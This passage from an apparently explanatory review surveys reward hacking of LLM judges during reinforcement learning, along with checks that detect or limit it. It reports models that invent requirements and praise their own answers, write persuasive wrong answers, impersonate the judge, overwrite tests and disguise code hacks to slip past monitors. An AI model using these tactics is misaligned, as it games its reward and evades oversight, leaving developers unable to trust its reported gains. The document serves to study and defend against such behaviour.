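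The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, in comparisons of answers on Arena-Hard-V2. Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama model with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. Training rewarded each answer for the share of the model's other answers to the same prompt that it beat. The table shows win rates in percent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
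|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise training judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-answer training judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The second Llama model added requirements to the user's request, met them, and praised its own answer for meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked the opposing answer down for ignoring them. This trick suits pairwise judging, which may be why the model did so much better on hard prompts than the one trained on single scores.

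Neither error bars nor style control would have revealed the exploitation. The 90.8% score has a confidence interval of 88.5% to 92.6%. Without style control, the same model scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the adjustment removed some of its advantage but still left it level with o3. The opponents were Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. Liu and colleagues report no win rate against the original Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker opponent, but it would probably have been at least as high.

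Stricter instructions to the judge didn't help. The original prompt already marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judge to give very low scores to answers crafted to get high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt's format and content to target this pattern and added rules to the system prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the deception.

The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so the starting model matters. DeepSeek-R1 was only a competitor in the experiment, and nobody tested whether it would overrate these answers as a judge. R1 can be swayed by false claims about majority opinion, which is a reason for caution, but the answers that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 rated highly might not sway it.

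### Wrong answers that several judges accept

On open-ended requests, someone has to read the answers to discover the deception, but on math problems it can be counted exactly. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school word problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known solutions. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, so its accuracy stayed low and there were many errors to exploit.

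The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. The wrong answers the judge accepted were also shorter than before training, so padding does not explain the inflation.

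Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Of the three runs, the table shows the one with the smallest effect. The margin is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
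| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

Combining judges works when they make different mistakes. If two judges each accept half of the wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. But if both judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, up to half get past both, and training that makes errors more plausible fools both. Using the three judges' joint verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

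A different reward did prevent the inflation. The judge first solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It therefore accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, provided the two models' mistakes are independent. Across three training runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

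The order of the judge's steps seems to matter most. Telling the judge to recompute the solution while it looked at the model's answer left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. Having it write its own answer before comparing the two cut the rate to 1.2%, even though the model's answer was still in view. A chain of thought may therefore offer little protection if the judge starts from the answer it is supposed to check. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't carry over directly to open-ended writing such as a travel blog post.

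Low accuracy made this experiment an extreme case. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and got 84% of answers right, the gap after training was only 9 points. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

Zhou's judge scored single answers, but a short calculation shows what the same exploit could do to a win rate. Suppose a pairwise judge prefers an answer it would accept to one it would reject, and otherwise declares a tie. With ties as half-wins, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two pass rates:

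50% + ½ × (93.8% − 71.6%) = 61.1%

The aligned model would appear to have improved modestly, although it was no more accurate than its base, so an inflated win rate can look ordinary. This is only an illustration, because a real pairwise judge might detect an error when it is shown a better answer alongside.

### Better judges and stronger models

Developers can't always avoid training on a judge, so it would help to know which judges take longest to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of word problems, using 12 combinations of model and judge. Each judge received a single solution without the reference answer and output yes or no without reasoning.

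The table shows the seven judges that Wang paired with the smaller model. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction, measured over steps 101 to 150, is the share of initially rejected wrong answers that training has in effect made acceptable to the judge. Accuracy is measured on held-out problems.

| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
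|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |

Training fooled the better judges less. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone was a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. For example, it accepted an answer that set up every step correctly but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

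No combination raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward had limited that model's gains. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the best judge can't be attributed to the judge.

Two planned comparisons in Wang's study went against the competing idea that a judge takes longer to exploit when it is far more capable than the model it trains. In one, the 0.5B model under the 3B Qwen judge reached a fooled fraction of one half in about 26 steps, against 90 for the 1.5B model under the 7B judge, even though the capability gap was larger for the 0.5B model. The other comparison pointed the same way. Still, 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality. The study also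 hardly covers the case that worries people most, a judge clearly weaker than the model it trains, because the only judge smaller than its model solved the problems about equally well.

### An accident with GPT-4o

Researchers also find judge hacking when they aren't looking for it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes an odd result from a project on teaching models when to decline a question. The project had 16 training runs, using four base models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o graded each answer individually against a reference answer. Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a question set it had not trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

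On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 5.3% of the base model's answers correct and 31.3% of the model's answers at the end of training. The share of answers containing the reference answer went from 8.0% to 6.7%. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so far below the training curve, and word matching can miss correct answers written in a different form. But neither problem explains why GPT-4o's score rose about sixfold while the share of matches barely changed.

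The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. The judge, GPT-4o, accepted many wrong answers even though it was given the correct ones. When Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, the scores stayed between 32% and 34%, so repeated judging would have made the false result look reliable.

To test whether formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure the answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The base model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The hacked model's HotpotQA score fell by 4 points, which Su attributes to its answers already having the style the judge scored highest. But its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, which doesn't fit that explanation. GPT-4o may have corrected a few facts while reformatting, so the test probably overstates the effect of formatting alone.

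Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers mean the same, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt helped, because the problem had occurred with the old prompt in only one run out of 16.

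## Checks that detect or limit exploitation

Stricter judging prompts and votes among several judges did not stop judge hacking in the experiments described earlier. Other options range from auditing the judge before training to having people review the wins afterward. Several have reduced or exposed exploitation, but all miss some exploits.

### Auditing the judge before training

A developer can audit a judge by showing it answers known to be bad and counting how many it accepts. The false-positive rates show where the judge is weak, but not which weaknesses the model will learn to exploit during training. Even if the judge would accept a certain kind of bad answer nine times in ten, that doesn't matter if the model never writes that kind of answer.

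*Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies how often the starting model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying this product, called exposure, by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 answers per step, as in the study, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 30% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second trick as the bigger problem, but the first will probably spread sooner.

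The study tested this idea on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven judges that compared each answer with a reference. It covered 14 known types of empty or manipulative answer. The ordinary model almost never wrote them (19 in 174,760 attempts), so the team first fine-tuned it to produce each type at a chosen rate. Exploitation then appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the type with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted the right type in 6 of those runs, and the model's tendency to write each type would, on its own, have predicted it in 2.

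Exposure also roughly predicted when a type of bad answer would start to increase rapidly. No type with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step did so in the main runs. The team recorded predictions before six further runs, each with only two types of bad answer added, and correctly predicted the type and the period of onset in all six.

Blocking one loophole helped little. Four runs were repeated with a rule that rejected one type of answer. In two of them, the rule blocked the type that the judge accepted most often, but the model had been exploiting a different type and continued to do so. In the other two, the rule blocked the type that the model had exploited first, and another type took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had appeared in the original runs.

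Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit could be the only rewarded answer in its group, so it counted about 2.6 times as much as an exploit on an easy problem.

The audits took about 12 hours on one data-center GPU, which is little compute compared with a failed training run. But they cover only tricks that someone has already thought of. A list of empty answers would not have included the invented usage policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b. The study also used one small model with tricks planted in advance. Exposure predicted only the first exploit, and in several runs a type that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced it.

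An audit can also supply training data for fixing the judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained judges on 20,000 superficial non-answers labeled as wrong, mixed with 160,000 ordinary examples. In later tests, the retrained judges accepted almost none of the non-answers, including kinds they hadn't been trained on, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders.

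### Tracking a second judge during training

A second judge can score the model's answers at regular intervals without contributing to the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the second judge. It cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so using it for every training answer would have been expensive.

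Both judges scored the model on a separate medical benchmark. The scores they gave rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then fell while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44.

A change in the gap between the two judges' scores matters more than the gap's size, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. This divergence doesn't prove hacking, though, since the held-out judge's errors may change as the answers do. For instance, it might give lower scores to a harmless style that the model has learned.

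Yang and colleagues also tried to make the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. This raised the held-out score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter model's held-out science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training.

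In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the training judge against three stronger judges. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The better training judge therefore gave much less undeserved credit, but it still gave some throughout training.

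Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the model is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities should move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure followed the stronger judges' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. The check can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself, however, because it uses answers written with the rubric as the target.

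*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to test automated detectors of judge exploitation. It adds known biases to a judge, so researchers know which exploit a detector should find in the training outputs.

### Giving the judge a critic

A weak judge may miss an error that it would catch if it were pointed out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a short argument against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes that judged the answer correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining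 share.

The team measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the true correctness of the answers. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily in ordinary training without a critic, while the reward kept rising, but remained stable for much longer with a critic.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Rewarding correct answers directly reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and direct reward. The two-point difference is somewhat uncertain because it compares four pooled debate runs, which had different settings, with three ordinary runs. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas it declined in ordinary training. This stability is more useful than the higher peak because developers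 have no answer key on open-ended tasks to show them when to stop training.

Debate training needs more steps, partly because only half of each batch trains the model to solve problems. The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, so the team limited objections to 50 to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

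A simpler alternative, showing the judge two solutions side by side, failed. The model exploited this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, although Kenton and colleagues had expected the comparison to make the judge harder to fool, since a correct solution might expose a wrong one. Training on the same pairwise comparisons that produce a win rate may therefore be risky. All of these results come from mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error, so a critic may help less with a travel blog post.

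### Penalizing answers that look like exploits

Another approach uses a monitor to check each answer for signs of hacking during training, then penalizes or discards the answers it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B on three tasks with known loopholes. The model could overwrite the tests that checked its code, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or fill a biography with invented facts. The monitor was either a much larger Qwen model that read the answers or a probe, a small classifier that read the internal activations of the model being trained.

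Simple penalties failed in most of the coding runs, even though the monitors had been accurate beforehand. The model learned to surround its hacks with explanations, which made the large Qwen model less likely to flag them. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacked answers when there was no monitor and in 29% when there was one.

To test whether accuracy was the problem, the team simulated monitors by randomly reversing correct labels. Even at 70% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The model couldn't exploit the simulated errors because they followed no pattern. A monitor that is wrong 10% of the time may therefore be much less useful than its accuracy suggests if one feature causes most of its errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also reports a case where the more accurate judge was exploited more often. Fine-tuning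 raised the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the model in training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

The size of the penalty involves a trade-off. With a small penalty, the model kept hacking and incurred occasional penalties. Larger ones suppressed more hacking but strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave almost no correct answers. Discarding flagged answers stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, though it still found hacks that the probe had never detected. Discarding didn't help when the monitor was a language model.

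Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. This fits the loophole study's finding about hard problems, because a model that often earns reward honestly has less to gain from an exploit.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable monitor, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. Compared with no monitoring, this cut hacking by 23 percentage points in the medical task and 86 in the biography task, where a simple monitor had not reduced hacking. The probe remained weak in the biography task even with the improvements, cutting hacking by only 9 points. In all three tasks the researchers knew the loophole and could measure it, which a developer training a general assistant usually can't do.

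### A held-out judge with different instructions

The obvious check after training is to repeat the comparison with a judge that the developer did not use to train the model, tune the training, or choose a checkpoint. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the training judge's weaknesses, and the check requires only one more evaluation.

But exploits often transfer to other judges. In the coding task, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges from other developers, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the deceptive Llama model also fooled GPT-4.1, a held-out judge. A sharp drop in win rate under a held-out judge is good evidence of a problem, but a steady win rate may only mean that the exploit works on both judges.

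The held-out judge also needs different instructions from the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with the strong judge and a rubric to its base model. Three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when asked about overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

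The rubrics help explain this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. No human raters checked which set of verdicts was right, but the example shows that a new judge given the old instructions can repeat a mistake those instructions caused.

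### Why a panel adds less than it seems

If one held-out judge can be fooled, a vote among several may help, and it is powerful when the judges make independent errors. Suppose each of three judges picks the better answer 80% of the time and either answer is equally likely to be better. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If they always make the same errors, the odds are only 4 to 1, as with a single judge.

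Real panels lie between these extremes. The usual summary is the effective number of votes,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine judges supplied about 2.2 effective votes, and no number of similar judges could supply more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

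The panel's majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the other two. But an evaluator can't know which judge is best without labeled examples, so a panel still protects against choosing a less accurate one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds that better judges can make even more similar errors. The table shows results on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

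| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small models and six frontier models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the third row come from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five small models to the six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each did better alone. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a set of safety comparisons. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which judges share errors before choosing how to combine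 their votes.

Treating a panel's votes as separate data points overstates certainty, just as treating repeated verdicts that way does. In up to 28% of samples of 100 pairs, a test on the pooled votes showed a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

These correlations come from ordinary answers. After a model is trained against a judge, a panel may agree more because the model's answers have become better at fooling all its members. A panel is most useful when its members disagree, since the disputed prompts are good candidates for human review.

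### Prompts with checkable answers

Some prompts have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result, coding tasks with tests, or requests for exactly five items. An evaluator can mix a few hundred of these prompts into the evaluation, have the judge compare the responses as usual, and check the answers separately. The developer should keep these prompts out of training and checkpoint selection.

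If the aligned model wins far more often than the base model on prompts with known answers but is no more accurate, its extra wins come from something other than correctness. The most informative cases are those where the base model is right and the aligned model is wrong. The share of these that the judge awards to the aligned model measures how often it accepts a false win, and should be close to zero on factual questions.

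A small subset gives only a rough estimate. If the two models differ in correctness on 30 of 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±5 points. The check also covers only the tasks in the subset. A model might solve mathematics problems without exploiting the judge but exploit it in creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

### Human review of the wins

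People can review the answers that a program can't check. The evaluator samples the aligned model's wins at random, since a developer who picks examples by hand may pick good ones. The evaluator then removes the model names and the judge's verdicts, shuffles the order of the answers and asks reviewers which is better. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's chain of thought, because a fluent justification could persuade them too.

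A small sample of wins can reveal a common exploit. If 10% of the wins depend on the same exploit, a random sample of 30 wins has a 96% chance of including at least one case. Researchers also discovered the invented policies described earlier by reading answers. Estimating a human win rate requires a random sample of all comparisons, because a sample of wins leaves out those where the judge wrongly favored the base model. Sampling all comparisons also keeps reviewers from guessing that the judge preferred the same model every time.

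Having people judge two hundred comparisons would cost about $60 at the crowdworker prices in *AlpacaFarm*, though specialists charge far more. Crowdworkers may not be good enough. People also prefer confident, well-presented answers and can't always tell when one is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on human feedback can produce convincing answers with factual flaws. Reviewers need enough time, access to sources and the means to run code. Their approval is weak evidence of correctness on questions beyond their expertise.

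### A control answer without content

An evaluator can also test the judge with contentless answers to every prompt. The judge compares them with the base model's answers under exactly the same procedure it uses for the aligned model. If the evaluation is sound, their win rate should be near zero. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a constant answer unrelated to the prompts can achieve top-ranked scores on popular automatic benchmarks.

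Another useful control pairs the aligned model's own answers with the wrong prompts. These answers keep the model's length, formatting and tone but no longer address the request. If they win often, the judge is rewarding presentation. Each control requires one more run of the judge and can also expose simple bugs, such as a parser that records unreadable verdicts as wins.

A judge that gives the control a low score may still be exploitable. The constant answer in that study was designed to cheat, and a plain empty answer might have lost every comparison with the same judges. Similarly, an exploit that depends on the request, such as adding requirements to it and then meeting them, may stop working when the answers are assigned to the wrong prompts.

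### Statistics to publish beside the win rate

An evaluator can compute some warning signs in a few minutes from answers already collected. The evaluator should compute them for both the aligned model and the base model, because the aligned model's rate means little without the base model's for comparison.

| Statistic | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | A large change in either direction | Useful detail, or less padding |
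| Refusal rate on harmless requests | A rise | Some requests were less harmless than they looked |
| Share of answers that address the judge or grade themselves | A rise | The user asked for a self-assessment |
| Gap between the training judge and the held-out judge | Growth from one checkpoint to the next | The held-out judge dislikes a harmless change in style |

A fall in length can be a warning too, since the wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted became shorter during training.

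The third statistic would have been revealing in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Without a critic, the generator began to impersonate the judge or a critic and to comment on its own success. It did this in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. A search for words such as "judge", "evaluation" and "grade" would find many of these answers, and someone can read the matches to discard false alarms.

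In the same run, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An evaluator using a reasoning judge could watch for a similar change by tracking the length of the judge's chain of thought.

These statistics work best when they are not part of the reward. If training penalizes the word "judge", the model may learn to praise its answers without using that word, just as the coding model learned to disguise its hacks.

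### Reading the signals together

Suppose an aligned model wins 85% of comparisons with its base under the training judge and 70% under a held-out judge. Human reviewers then compare 200 randomly chosen pairs, without ties, and prefer the aligned model in 104 (52%). The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%.

If the judges each compared 500 pairs, random variation can't explain gaps this large. The drop from 85% to 70% suggests that part of the apparent gain depends on the training judge. The interval for the human reviewers' win rate excludes 70%, so the held-out judge also overrates the aligned model by their standards. Both judges rate the aligned model as better, but they would also be expected to agree if they shared a weakness.

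The human result is compatible with a true win rate of either 45%, which would mean the model had become worse, or 59%, which would be a worthwhile improvement, so it doesn't show that training failed.

The gap between the judges and the reviewers could also come from a bias that was present from the start. An earlier checkpoint can help separate the two explanations. If the training judge gave that checkpoint 65% and reviewers gave it 60%, further training raised the judge's figure by 20 points, to 85%, while the reviewers' figure fell by 8, to 52%. That pattern suggests exploitation, but with 200 human comparisons for each checkpoint, the 8-point fall has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the evaluator would need more human comparisons to be confident that quality had declined.

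The quickest way to find out why the judge and the reviewers disagree is to read the disputed pairs. Suppose the held-out judge preferred the aligned model's answer in 140 of the 200 reviewed pairs, and the reviewers confirmed 84 of those wins and rejected 56. If most of the 56 rejected answers cite sources that don't exist, the evaluator has found the exploit and can search for it in the remaining answers. If they have nothing obvious in common, the judge and the reviewers may simply be applying different criteria.
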